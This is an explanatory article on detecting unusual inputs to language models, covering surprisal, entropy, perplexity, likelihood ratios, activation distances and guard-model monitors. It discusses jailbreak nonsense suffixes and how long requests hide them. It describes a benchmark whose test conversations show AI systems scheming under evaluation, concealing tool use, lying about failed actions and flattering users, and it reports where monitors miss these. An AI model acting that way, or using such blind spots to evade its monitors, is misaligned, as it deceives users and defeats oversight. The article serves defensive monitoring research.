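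A loop is stronger evidence of unusual input when the model rarely loops on ordinary input. Nougat rarely looped on familiar pages, so a loop is some evidence that the page is unfamiliar. A loop in the Pythia models would be almost no evidence of unusual input, because they looped on most ordinary sentences.

Confident predictions can also come from memorised text. If a model confidently predicts a long series of names and figures that can't be inferred from earlier in the prompt, the passage probably appeared many times in its training data. The input is then very familiar, but the result still matters to someone using the passage to test the model's reasoning. To rule out copying from the prompt, a user can remove any earlier occurrence of the passage and check whether the predictions remain confident.

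A fixed refusal or stock opening needs to be compared with how the model usually begins its answers. If a post-trained model begins nearly every answer with the same phrase, a confident first token gives no information about a particular prompt. Confidence is more suspicious if the model usually has several ways to begin but is suddenly certain after a page of random tokens, since nothing in those tokens could justify it. The model may be responding only to the chat template around them.

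## Comparing the prediction with the token that came

*Star Wars* opens with the line "A long time ago in a galaxy far, far away". *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows a version that reads "in a galaxy somewhat far away". A language model that has learned the line predicts "far" confidently after "galaxy". That prediction has low entropy, so a check for flat predictions misses the change, which is detectable only from the surprisal of "somewhat".

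Suppose the model gives "far" a probability of 0.99 and divides the other 0.01 equally among 100 tokens, including "somewhat". The entropy is 0.10 nats, or 1.1 effective choices, while the surprisal of "somewhat" is −ln 0.0001 = 9.21 nats. The gap, which in the rest of this section means surprisal minus entropy, is 9.11 nats.

The prediction may become flatter after the odd word, because the model then has to continue a strange text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tests for this delayed effect. It swaps one word in a model's own answer, averages surprisal and entropy over the next eight tokens, and subtracts the averages for an unaltered answer to the same question. A rise in either shows that the swap disturbed the model's predictions, even if the rest of the answer reads normally. The window is short because the benchmark is meant to detect a brief disturbance.

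### When surprisal and entropy should agree

Entropy is the expected surprisal when the next token comes from the model's own distribution, so the gap averages zero for such tokens. In the galaxy example, "far" comes next 99% of the time, with a gap of −0.09 nats, and one of the other tokens comes next 1% of the time, with a gap of 9.11 nats, so the weighted average is zero.

A single large gap is weak evidence of anything unusual. If a model sampled its own text at 1,000 positions like this one, about ten of the tokens would be as surprising as "somewhat". The average over many tokens is more informative. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that for text a model generates, mean surprisal (the logarithm of perplexity) approaches mean entropy as the text grows longer. If sₙ and Hₙ are the surprisal and entropy at position n, then for any ε >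 0

Pr( |(1/N) Σₙ (sₙ − Hₙ)| > ε ) → 0 as N → ∞

The result holds only if the user calculates both quantities from the distribution that the model sampled from. If the model sampled only from its 100 most likely tokens, for example, the user has to set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those of the 100 so that they sum to one. The proof also needs an upper limit on surprisal, which exists if every token that the model can sample has some minimum probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰. The proof doesn't assume that tokens are independent or that the text is of the same kind throughout.

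For a finite text, the size of a normal gap depends on how much surprisal varies. At one position, the standard deviation of surprisal is

λ = √( Σᵢ pᵢ (ln pᵢ)² − H² )

and Mudireddy and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of the mean gap over N tokens as (1/N) √(Σₙ λₙ²). If λ were 2 nats everywhere, this would be 0.45 nats for 20 tokens and 0.06 nats for 1,000. A mean gap of half a nat would therefore be unremarkable in a short prompt but extreme in a long document.

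The researchers checked the result on text from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Mean surprisal stayed within two of these standard deviations of mean entropy, even for very long outputs, which can become repetitive and ungrammatical.

### Gaps above and below zero

When the text comes from elsewhere, the gap can have either sign. If qᵢ is the true probability of token i, the expected gap is

Σᵢ qᵢ (−ln pᵢ) − H(p)

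It is positive if improbable tokens come more often than the model predicts, and negative if they come less often.

Mudireddy and colleagues found both cases with Llama 3.1 8B. On an article from *Harper's Magazine* and on a text by OpenAI's o1 pro, mean surprisal was several standard deviations above mean entropy. Part of this gap may come from the method, which kept only about 100 tokens at each position. This lowers the entropy, but the text could still contain the omitted tokens.

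On excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, mean surprisal was several standard deviations below mean entropy. The model had memorised these passages, and its mean entropy on *Alice* was only 0.08 nats. It still gave about 1% of the probability at each position to other tokens, so a continuation sampled from it would depart from the book after about 100 tokens. The excerpts contain no such departures, which is why their surprisal was below the entropy. An abnormally low gap can therefore mean that a text is extremely familiar to the model.

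A gap of zero doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. If a model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, both have a surprisal of 0.69 nats, which is also the entropy. The gap is then zero whichever of the two comes, so it carries no information about the text. Large positive and negative gaps can also cancel out, giving an average of zero.

Kempton, Rozanova and colleagues (2026), in *DMAP*, propose a stricter test that uses the position of each token in the model's ranking:

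1. Sort the vocabulary from the most to the least likely token.
2. Add up the probabilities of all tokens more likely than the one that came. Call the sum a.
3. Add the probability of the token that came. Call the result b.
4. Draw a random number between a and b.

In the example "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, and "the" is the second most likely token. If "the" comes next, the number lies between 0.44 and 0.77. If the model sampled the text, the numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the chance of landing in each interval equals its length. The text uses unlikely tokens more often than the model predicts if too many numbers are near 1, and less often if too many are near 0.

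To test for evenness, Kempton and colleagues divide the range into k = (2T)^(1/3) equal bins for a text of T tokens. If fᵢ is the share of numbers in bin i, they calculate

χ² = T k Σᵢ (fᵢ − 1/k)²

and compare it with the standard chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A text of 4,000 tokens gets 20 bins, each of which should hold about 200 numbers. The researchers recommend at least ten tokens per bin, and with 40 bins they could recognise clear patterns by about 2,000 tokens. The test therefore suits a collection of documents better than a single short prompt.

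They also describe a version that gives more weight to positions with high entropy, where the choice of token usually carries more information. This version is poorly suited to finding words like "somewhat", which are odd because they appear where entropy is low.

Several detectors of machine-written text assume that machines choose more likely tokens than people do. The test showed that this assumption is mistaken and that a change in the sampling setting alone can make such detectors fail. When base models sampled from their 50 most likely tokens, three of the detectors had AUROCs of 46–95%. When the models sampled from the full distribution instead, the AUROCs fell to 20–49%, which is worse than guessing.

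### Surprisal and entropy on nonsense strings

The LessWrong post also tests how surprisal and entropy respond to plainly abnormal text. Attackers sometimes add machine-generated nonsense to a request to try to make a chatbot comply with it. The post runs GPT-2 on such prompts and compares the plain-English request with the nonsense that follows. The figures below are approximate surprisal and entropy values divided by GPT-2's maximum entropy of 10.8 nats.

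| Quantity | Request | Nonsense string |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Surprisal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Surprisal minus entropy | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Entropy was about 6.5 nats in both parts, so a check for flat predictions would have had little to work with. Surprisal rose from about 4.3 nats to 9.7. (The last row isn't exactly the difference between the other two because the figures describe the middle of each distribution.)

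The post calls the combined score "surprise-surprise":

S₂ = (s − H) / ln V

where V is the size of the vocabulary. It proposes that 0 means normal and 1 means bizarre, but the requests were centred on −0.2. One likely reason is that the post shows the scores as box plots, which mark the median. Most tokens are a little less surprising than the model expects, and a few are much more surprising, so the median can be negative even when the average is zero. In the galaxy example, the gap is negative 99% of the time. A user should therefore compare S₂ with its values for a baseline set instead of treating zero as normal.

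The score separated the two parts more clearly than surprisal did, but the post gives no AUROC or false positive rate for it. The work was a project for an introductory course on AI safety, and according to the post, the score still needs validation on other models and in other contexts.

### How a long text hides a short anomaly

Perplexity averages surprisal over the whole text, so a long ordinary passage can hide a short abnormal one. To show this, the LessWrong post models each prompt as a request with a perplexity of 10 and a string of about 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. It assumes that the request barely affects the probabilities of the tokens in the string. For an average request of 14.5 tokens, the overall perplexity is

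exp( (14.5 ln 10 + 28 ln 25,000) / 42.5 ) = exp(7.46) ≈ 1,730

The same string after longer requests gives:

| Tokens in the request | Overall perplexity |
|---|---|
| 14.5 | 1,730 |
| 100 | 55 |
| 200 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 12 |

GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary prompts from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, was mostly between 10 and 90. A nonsense string followed by a 100-token request therefore doesn't make the prompt's overall perplexity unusual. Simulated prompts from this simple model closely matched the real ones. The post also found that real prompts of nearly 1,000 tokens that contained a nonsense string were hard to distinguish from prompts without one.

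A windowed score avoids much of this dilution. The text is divided into windows of, say, 20 tokens, and the score is the highest mean surprisal of any window. A window entirely inside the string has a mean surprisal of ln 25,000 = 10.1 nats, however long the request is. But a long window mixes the anomaly with ordinary text, and a short one can raise an alarm over a single rare name. Long texts also contain more windows, so they are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

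Hostile text can be fluent enough to keep perplexity within the ordinary range, even when perplexity is measured over separate windows of the text.

### Detecting a lasting change in entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a small change that persists over many tokens. Their baseline is the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before each user's message. They calculate the median entropy m over the system prompt and a robust estimate σ of its spread. Each token in the user's message then gets a standardised entropy

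Zₜ = (Hₜ − m) / σ

and the detector keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The total can't fall below zero, so a long ordinary opening can't build up a negative total that would hide a later change. The constant k sets how large a rise the detector ignores, and the main tests use k = 0. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. If h is 10, one token with Z = 4 isn't enough, but nine successive tokens with Z = 1.2 bring the total to 10.8 and trigger an alarm. The last position at which the total was zero gives an estimate of where the change began.

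The researchers tested the detector on six chat models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, using 1,012 hostile prompts and 1,012 ordinary ones for each model. They chose ordinary prompts with a similar range of perplexities to the hostile ones, so overall perplexity was no better than guessing at telling them apart. The running total had AUROCs of 82–91%, compared with 77–91% for the best windowed perplexity score on each model. It scored higher on four models, the same on one and lower on one.

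To find out where the advantage came from, they tried both quantities with both methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows the AUROCs:

| Method | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| Highest value at any single token | 78.3% | 70.6% |

Using a running total improved the results much more than choosing surprisal over entropy did, though surprisal did better with either method. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still used entropy for their main detector because the system prompt gives a natural baseline for it.

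Entropy was therefore useful here, although it hardly changed in the LessWrong test. The two tests used different models and different kinds of hostile text, and a running total can also pick up differences too small to notice at individual tokens.

The running total can also climb on ordinary text. With k = 0, it tends to reach higher values the longer the text runs, even if Z varies randomly around an average of zero. A few very uncertain positions also pull mean entropy above the median, so the average Z is positive. A larger k reduces both problems but makes small changes harder to detect. Because the total responds only to rising entropy, it misses unusual text that makes predictions more peaked.

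Entropy may also change for harmless reasons, such as when a user asks a factual question and then requests a poem. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that ordinary prompts unlike those used for calibration could trigger alarms, and they recommend using the detector as a first filter, before a safety classifier that needs more compute. In a stream of 17,297 mostly ordinary prompts, filtering this way reduced calls to the classifier by 17–22% at the thresholds that gave the best overall accuracy score.

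### Text that is too probable

A deeper problem with looking only for high surprisal is that unusual data can be more probable than ordinary data. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, each flip has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect that a different coin had been flipped.

| Sequence of 100 flips | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Total probability | Mean surprisal (nats) |
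|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.003% | 0.105 |
| 90 heads, 10 tails | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13% | 0.325 |

All heads is 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, but there are 17 trillion sequences with ten tails. The coin therefore produces between 5 and 15 tails about 94% of the time. The typical set consists of the sequences whose mean surprisal is close to the entropy. All heads is outside it because its mean surprisal is too low. A detector that flags only high surprisal would rate all heads as the most normal result possible.

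Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar effect in image models in 2018. They trained models to assign probabilities to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher likelihood (the probability of the whole input) than the CIFAR-10 images they had trained on. The same happened with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes this result as a paradox. The coin example suggests one explanation, that simple images can be individually probable even though the model would rarely generate one.

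In the coin example, the gap between surprisal and entropy would catch the problem, since it is −0.22 nats per flip when every flip is heads. The gap is less reliable in a language model, which updates its prediction after every token. Once a model predicts the repetition in the "transom" prompt, surprisal and entropy are both near zero, and so is the gap. To catch such a prompt, a user has to compare its perplexity with that of a baseline set and treat unusually low values as abnormal, as well as high ones.

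Zhang and colleagues found an even more extreme reversal in text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, and used likelihood to detect short film reviews from SST-2. The AUROC was 0.8%, so nearly every review was more probable than nearly every newsgroup post. This happened because the posts were much longer than the reviews. Perplexity corrects for length, but correcting for size would not resolve the paradox in images, because the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs are the same size.

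Perplexity has a related weakness when researchers use it to judge text generators. In this use, called generative perplexity, one model scores another's text, and a low score is supposed to indicate good text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* avoids this assumption by comparing each altered answer with a clean one. But many evaluations of diffusion language models, which revise many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, rely on this assumption. Franca and Tong (2026) show in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that nonsense can easily score well. They listed the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages and repeated the list until it filled 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 Large gave the result a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and between 19.3 and 110.5 for trained generators. With other list lengths, the score fell as low as 4.7.

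This is dilution in reverse, because the easily predicted repeats hide a very improbable first pass. If the repeats had zero surprisal, the first 400 tokens would have a mean surprisal of about 7.6 nats, or a perplexity of around 2,000. A windowed score would probably flag those tokens.

Franca and Tong explain the weakness with a formula. If G is the distribution of the generator's texts and R is that of the scoring model, the expected total surprisal of a text is

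H(G) + KL(G ‖ R)

A generator can lower its score by matching the scoring model more closely, which reduces the second term, or by writing less varied text, which reduces the first. It gets the lowest possible score by always writing the scoring model's most probable text.

Subtracting H(G), the entropy of the generator's complete texts, would remove the reward for repetitive output, but nobody can estimate H(G) reliably from a normal number of samples. It is different from the next-token entropy, which a user can read off at each position. If 1,024 sampled texts are all different, the simplest estimate of H(G) is ln 1,024 = 6.9 nats, whether the generator can write thousands of texts or billions.

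### Comparing two models

Another way to deal with text that is too probable is to compare its likelihood under two models. If p_in is the distribution of ordinary text and p_out is that of unusual text, the likelihood ratio is

S(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test detects more unusual inputs at the same false positive rate than a likelihood ratio test, if the distributions of usual and unusual inputs are both known. Using only the likelihood under the distribution of usual inputs amounts to assuming that all unusual inputs are equally probable. This is a poor assumption for text, because nearly all random strings of characters are gibberish, while most unusual documents are still written in a human language.

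Nobody knows p_out, so researchers use a substitute. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues proposed using a model of background statistics. Zhang and colleagues use a base model for p_out and, for p_in, the same model after fine-tuning on ordinary examples. The logarithm of the ratio is then the text's total surprisal under the fine-tuned model minus its total under the base model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has fine-tuned a model on legal documents:

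| Text | Surprisal, base model | Surprisal, fine-tuned model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long contract clause | 300 nats | 220 nats | −80 |
| A short line from a recipe | 40 nats | 50 nats | +10 |

The fine-tuned model gives the recipe a much higher likelihood than the contract clause because the recipe is shorter. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods still identifies the recipe as unusual, because fine-tuning made the contract clause more probable and the recipe less probable. The effects of rare words and difficult passages also tend to cancel out in the ratio, since both models find them improbable.

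Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs for Llama 2 7B:

| Ordinary text | Unusual text | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 film reviews | 0.8% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 75.5% | 100% |
| SNIPS, five kinds of request to an assistant | Two other kinds | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds of request | Requests of no listed kind | 82.1% | 91.7% |
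| Enron emails | Spam emails | 72.1% | 99.1% |
| Text messages | Spam messages | 96.0% | 86.6% |

The 20 Newsgroups results probably make the ratio look better than it is. Fine-tuning lowers the surprisal of ordinary text by some amount per token, so a long post builds up a strongly negative log ratio while a short review stays closer to zero. The SNIPS and CLINC150 results are better evidence, because both groups contain short requests of the same general type.

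Length can also make the ratio rank inputs in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with MetaMath, a version fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, and tried to use the ratio to distinguish general questions from school mathematics problems. On yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 5%. In the paper's examples, the log ratio was positive for every question and highest for the long mathematics problem, so the length of the mathematics problems may explain the reversal.

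The researchers got better results by letting MetaMath answer first and calculating the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC on BoolQ to 72%. MetaMath often forces general questions into its usual format. For example, it answered one about nuclear power plants in the United States with a needless calculation of percentages. This method is slower than checking the prompt because the model has to generate an answer first.

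The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on text messages, where spammers often misspell words to get past filters. The base model represents ordinary human language, so it also gives these misspellings low probability, and part of the signal cancels out. The same could happen with nonsense strings, which are improbable under both models.

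## How well these signals detect unusual text

Researchers have tested both the shape of a model's next-token distribution and the model's perplexity as detectors of unusual text, but results for one don't carry over to the other. Many studies also test detectors based on activations, which helps show what a user loses by looking only at probabilities. Studies of false answers, such as the one by Villani and colleagues, address a different task.

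### Summaries and translations

In 2022, Jie Ren and colleagues studied models that summarise or translate text. For example, a model trained to summarise BBC news often produced "All images are copyrighted" when given a CNN article. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ren's team found the perplexity of the model's output to be an unreliable sign of unusual input. They instead compared embeddings, the activations that represent each token.

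Hofmann and colleagues ran a similar comparison and added entropy, a direct measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are. They used a version of PEGASUS, a summarisation model from Google, fine-tuned on BBC articles. The unusual inputs were articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, articles from 38 news publications, Reddit posts and casual chat dialogues.

Entropy and perplexity both describe the summary that the model wrote, not the article it read. The model chose the tokens in its summary, so even perplexity depends largely on how peaked its predictions were. The table shows the AUROCs, with Mahalanobis distance for comparison:

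| Unusual input | Perplexity of the summary | Entropy while writing the summary | Mahalanobis distance of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 41.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% |
| 38 news publications | 52.9% | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| Reddit posts | 82.6% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Chat dialogues | 77.9% | 87.1% | 99.8% |
| Mean | 63.8% | 79.3% | 88.4% |

Entropy detected unusual text better than perplexity on every set. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, perplexity did worse than guessing, so the model was more often confident in its summaries of those articles than in its summaries of BBC ones. Stock sentences like the one about copyright may be part of the reason, because a model can confidently predict a sentence it has seen many times, whatever the article is about.

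Even entropy would be an unreliable way to detect unusual text. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of BBC articles, it missed 56% of the unusual inputs on average, and perplexity missed 63%.

In translation, entropy lost its advantage. The researchers trained a small transformer on English–French text from the 2015 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, and tested it on eight other collections. These are the AUROCs for six of them:

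| Unusual text | Perplexity of the translation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 91.3% | 74.9% |
| Film subtitles | 91.3% | 70.4% |
| Medicine | 73.1% | 50.5% |
| The Koran | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| News from 2014 | 59.2% | 71.0% |
| Law | 45.1% | 53.4% |
| Mean of all eight | 72.3% | 69.1% |

Perplexity was more than 20 points better than entropy on medical texts and subtitles, but 14 points worse on the Koran. Neither is a safe choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of unusual text to expect. At a false positive rate of 5%, both missed more than three-quarters of the unusual texts on average.

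Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to aleatoric uncertainty. A translation model's predictions are normally peaked because a sentence has few acceptable translations, so any extra uncertainty is easy to notice. In summarisation, predictions are often flat even on ordinary articles, since each has many acceptable summaries. Both probability scores came closer to the activation-based detectors in translation, which is consistent with this explanation. But entropy's AUROC was 10 points lower in translation than in summarisation, so normally peaked predictions don't guarantee good detection. The comparison is also loose because the unusual texts differed between the two tasks.

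### Agents that operate a screen

In *GEM*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested entropy and maximum-probability scores on agents that carry out instructions on a phone or computer using screenshots. An agent that doesn't recognise an unsupported request may take a harmful action, such as resetting the phone. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that reads text and images, on tasks from more than 70 Android apps. The unusual inputs came from eight other collections of tasks on phones, computers and web browsers.

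| Score | Phones | Computers | Web browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the most likely tokens | 67.1% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| Entropy of the output | 67.1% | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| Activations, last layer | 50.9% | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Activations, best layer | 76.1% | 89.7% | 89.8% |

Confidence and entropy have the same AUROC to two decimal places. The precision and recall that the paper reports for the separate collections are also consistent with a single division of the inputs, scored once with the ordinary tasks as the positive class and once with the unusual ones. The two rows are therefore best read as one result. That result is weak, because a cut-off that accepted 95% of the ordinary tasks would also have accepted at least 85% of the unusual ones.

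Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's outputs, which look much the same for familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The agent responds to every screen with one of a few kinds of action, such as clicking, scrolling or typing. An unfamiliar screen may therefore have little effect on the probabilities even if it leads to the wrong click.

The activations held more information, mostly in layers before the last. The ninth of the model's 28 layers gave the best results on four of the eight collections. Finding the best layer requires testing the layers on examples of unusual input, so 76–90% is probably optimistic for kinds of input that the user didn't foresee.

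The paper's own method measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for ordinary inputs, then checks whether that distance falls within one of several normal ranges. It classified 90% to 100% of inputs correctly, depending on the collection. Accuracy may be this high partly because the collections look different from one another, as desktop and phone screenshots do.

The summarisation, translation and screen tests all used models with a narrow job, so the researchers knew what counted as ordinary input. Hofmann and colleagues explain that similar tests are harder on large general-purpose models because developers often keep their training data private, the data is so broad that clearly unusual text is hard to find, and several phases of training make it unclear which data should count as ordinary. They also note that relatively few studies have examined OOD detection in generative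 language models. The results for entropy are therefore stronger evidence about specialised models than about a general chatbot.

### Distances between activations

Mahalanobis distance takes account not only of each activation's normal spread but also of activations that normally rise and fall together. Suppose two activations have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9:

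| Activations | Ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The second input is abnormal because its two activations have opposite signs, and these activations almost always have the same sign. Neither activation is unusual by itself, and both inputs are the same straight-line distance from the average.

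This correction can make a large difference on real text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 73.3% for Euclidean distance. The embeddings came from separate models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so these results don't show how well next-token probabilities detect unusual text.

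Ganguly and colleagues' detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags text that lies far from them in the embedding space. The better of its two versions had AUROCs of 96–99% on six sets of toxic text. Several of those sets consist of tweets, while the safe examples were mostly instructions to an assistant, so part of the success may come from recognising tweets. On XSTest, a set of short, plainly worded prompts, the two versions reached only 58% and 68%. A harmful request in ordinary wording can lie close to harmless ones in the embedding space.

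Ren's team averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a text before calculating its distance. Hofmann and colleagues show how this average can hide an anomaly. Suppose every token has two activations. An ordinary text contains one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and an unusual text contains one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Both texts have an average of (0, 0), so any distance calculated from the averages is the same for both.

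Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the simple average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w and token embeddings z₁, z₂, …, the pooled value is

s = Σₜ aₜ (w · zₜ), where aₜ = exp(β w · zₜ) / Σᵤ exp(β w · zᵤ)

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, w · z is 2 and −2 for the tokens of the ordinary text. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so s is 1.93. Both tokens of the unusual text have w · z = 0, so s is 0, and the two texts are now easy to distinguish. The method calculates s for many learned directions, subtracts the corresponding value for the training texts, and adds up the squared differences. If β = 0, every token has the same weight. If there are also as many directions as activations, the result is equivalent to Mahalanobis distance.

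AP-OOD had a mean AUROC of 98.9% on the articles in the summarisation test, compared with 88.4% for Mahalanobis distance. It learned its directions only from ordinary articles, but the researchers chose settings such as β by checking how well it detected a sample of general web text. Translation remained difficult. The best version of AP-OOD reached an AUROC of 77.4% on that test and missed 70% of the unusual texts at a false positive rate of 5%.

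### Perplexity on unfamiliar documents

Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small model that predicts text from left to right, as chatbots do. They treated its training data, a large public collection called the Pile, as ordinary text. The probability score was each document's perplexity, and the model generated no text. The results don't include entropy.

| Unusual documents | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
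|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 99.2% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Articles about long COVID | 89.5% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Clinical notes | 85.9% | 75.7% | 86.4% |
| Posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum | 65.1% | 35.3% | 88.0% |
| Companies' annual reports | 48.3% | 54.7% | 68.1% |
| Mean | 77.6% | 67.8% | 86.7% |

Perplexity did better than Mahalanobis distance on four of the five sets, so detectors that use activations aren't always better. It was almost perfect on Twitter posts but slightly worse than guessing on annual reports. Companies repeat much of the same legal and financial wording every year, which may make the reports easy to predict. Pythia's training data, the Pile, also contains a lot of web text, so some of the reports' wording may not be as unusual for Pythia as it was meant to be.

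A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many documents. Perplexity had an AUROC of 89.5% for the articles about long COVID, but it missed 69% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. At the same rate, it missed only 3% of Twitter posts. Ordinary text in the Pile ranges from source code to scientific papers, and its least predictable passages raise the perplexity cut-off needed to keep false positives at 5%.

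Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters, far fewer than any current chatbot. Larger models predict most text better, but this experiment does not show whether that would widen or narrow the gap between ordinary and unusual documents.

### Perplexity as an addition to a safety classifier

Developers often run a guard model alongside a chatbot to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues tested whether an OOD detector could catch harmful conversations that a guard model misses because they are unlike its training examples. Their benchmark is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

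Existing guard models have learned from so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one. The researchers therefore trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe, and left out seven kinds of failure:

- *Jailbreaks* are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules.
- In *deception about missing tools*, the assistant pretends that a tool exists or that a failed action succeeded.
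- In *hidden tool use*, it takes an action, such as sending private data to a third party, and conceals it.
- In *insecure code*, it answers a programming question with unsafe code.
- In *scheming*, its reasoning mentions that it may be under test and plans for a harmful outcome later.
- In *extreme sycophancy*, it flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- In *controlling* conversations, it tries to direct the user's life.

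The first four test sets involve prompts unlike those in the training set, and the other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual answers. The researchers used a language model to check that the defining feature of each failure was nearly absent from the training set. They also confirmed that simple measures such as length couldn't identify the test sets.

The benchmark tests perplexity, not the shape of the next-token distribution. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate pretrained model to predict whole safe conversations, including the user's messages, then calculated its average perplexity per token over each test conversation. An off-the-shelf model would give different values and might detect unusual text less well.

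The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ S_OOD

where λ sets the weight of the OOD detector. The researchers chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They set the cut-off so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised a false alarm. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor flagged, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
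|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Mean | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

Adding perplexity raised mean recall by 4.3 points, but the mean includes the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which the guard model already caught. For the seven unusual kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 36.3%. The improvement was largest for jailbreaks, at nearly 15 points. Perplexity did not usefully improve detection of insecure code or deception about missing tools, and it removed most of the little recall the guard model had on hidden tool use.

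Using perplexity and Mahalanobis distance together gave a mean of 45.7%, so the two detect partly different conversations. Accepting more false alarms also helps. The guard model alone reached 44.1% at a false positive rate of 2%, slightly more than it did with perplexity at 1%. But at equal false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the guard model always did better with perplexity than alone.

The researchers repeated the test with five other models. Perplexity raised mean recall by 2.8 to 5.4 points on four of them, but by only 0.2 points on Gemma 2 27B. They used the same training settings for every model size and suspect that those settings didn't suit Gemma 2 27B.

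Unusual conversations can also be harmless. To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's data cut its rate to 7.6% without reducing mean recall.

Twenty examples among tens of thousands may have such an effect because Swahili changes activations in a direction that hardly varies in English conversations. Suppose the standard deviation in that direction is 0.01 and Swahili moves the activations by 10 units, or 1,000 standard deviations. If 20 of 50,000 examples are in Swahili, the variance rises by about (20 / 50,000) × 10² = 0.04. The standard deviation becomes about 0.2, so the same Swahili text is now only 50 standard deviations away. These figures are invented,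 but typical Mahalanobis distances in the benchmark are between 50 and 100, so a reduction this large could bring a text back into the normal range.

A developer can therefore easily remove a false alarm after recognising it as harmless. However, someone first has to review the flagged conversations, and adding examples of a new kind of conversation could also make harmful conversations of that kind harder to detect.

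### Which changes are easy to detect

Text that differs greatly from ordinary input is generally easier to detect than text that differs slightly. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested entropy directly, using OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, as ordinary input. The standard model's AUROC was 61% on another set of easy school science questions, 69% on a harder set, 76% on medical questions and 78% on legal ones. The paper's Bayesian variants raised the best results for law and medicine to about 85%, but none exceeded 62% on the easy science questions.

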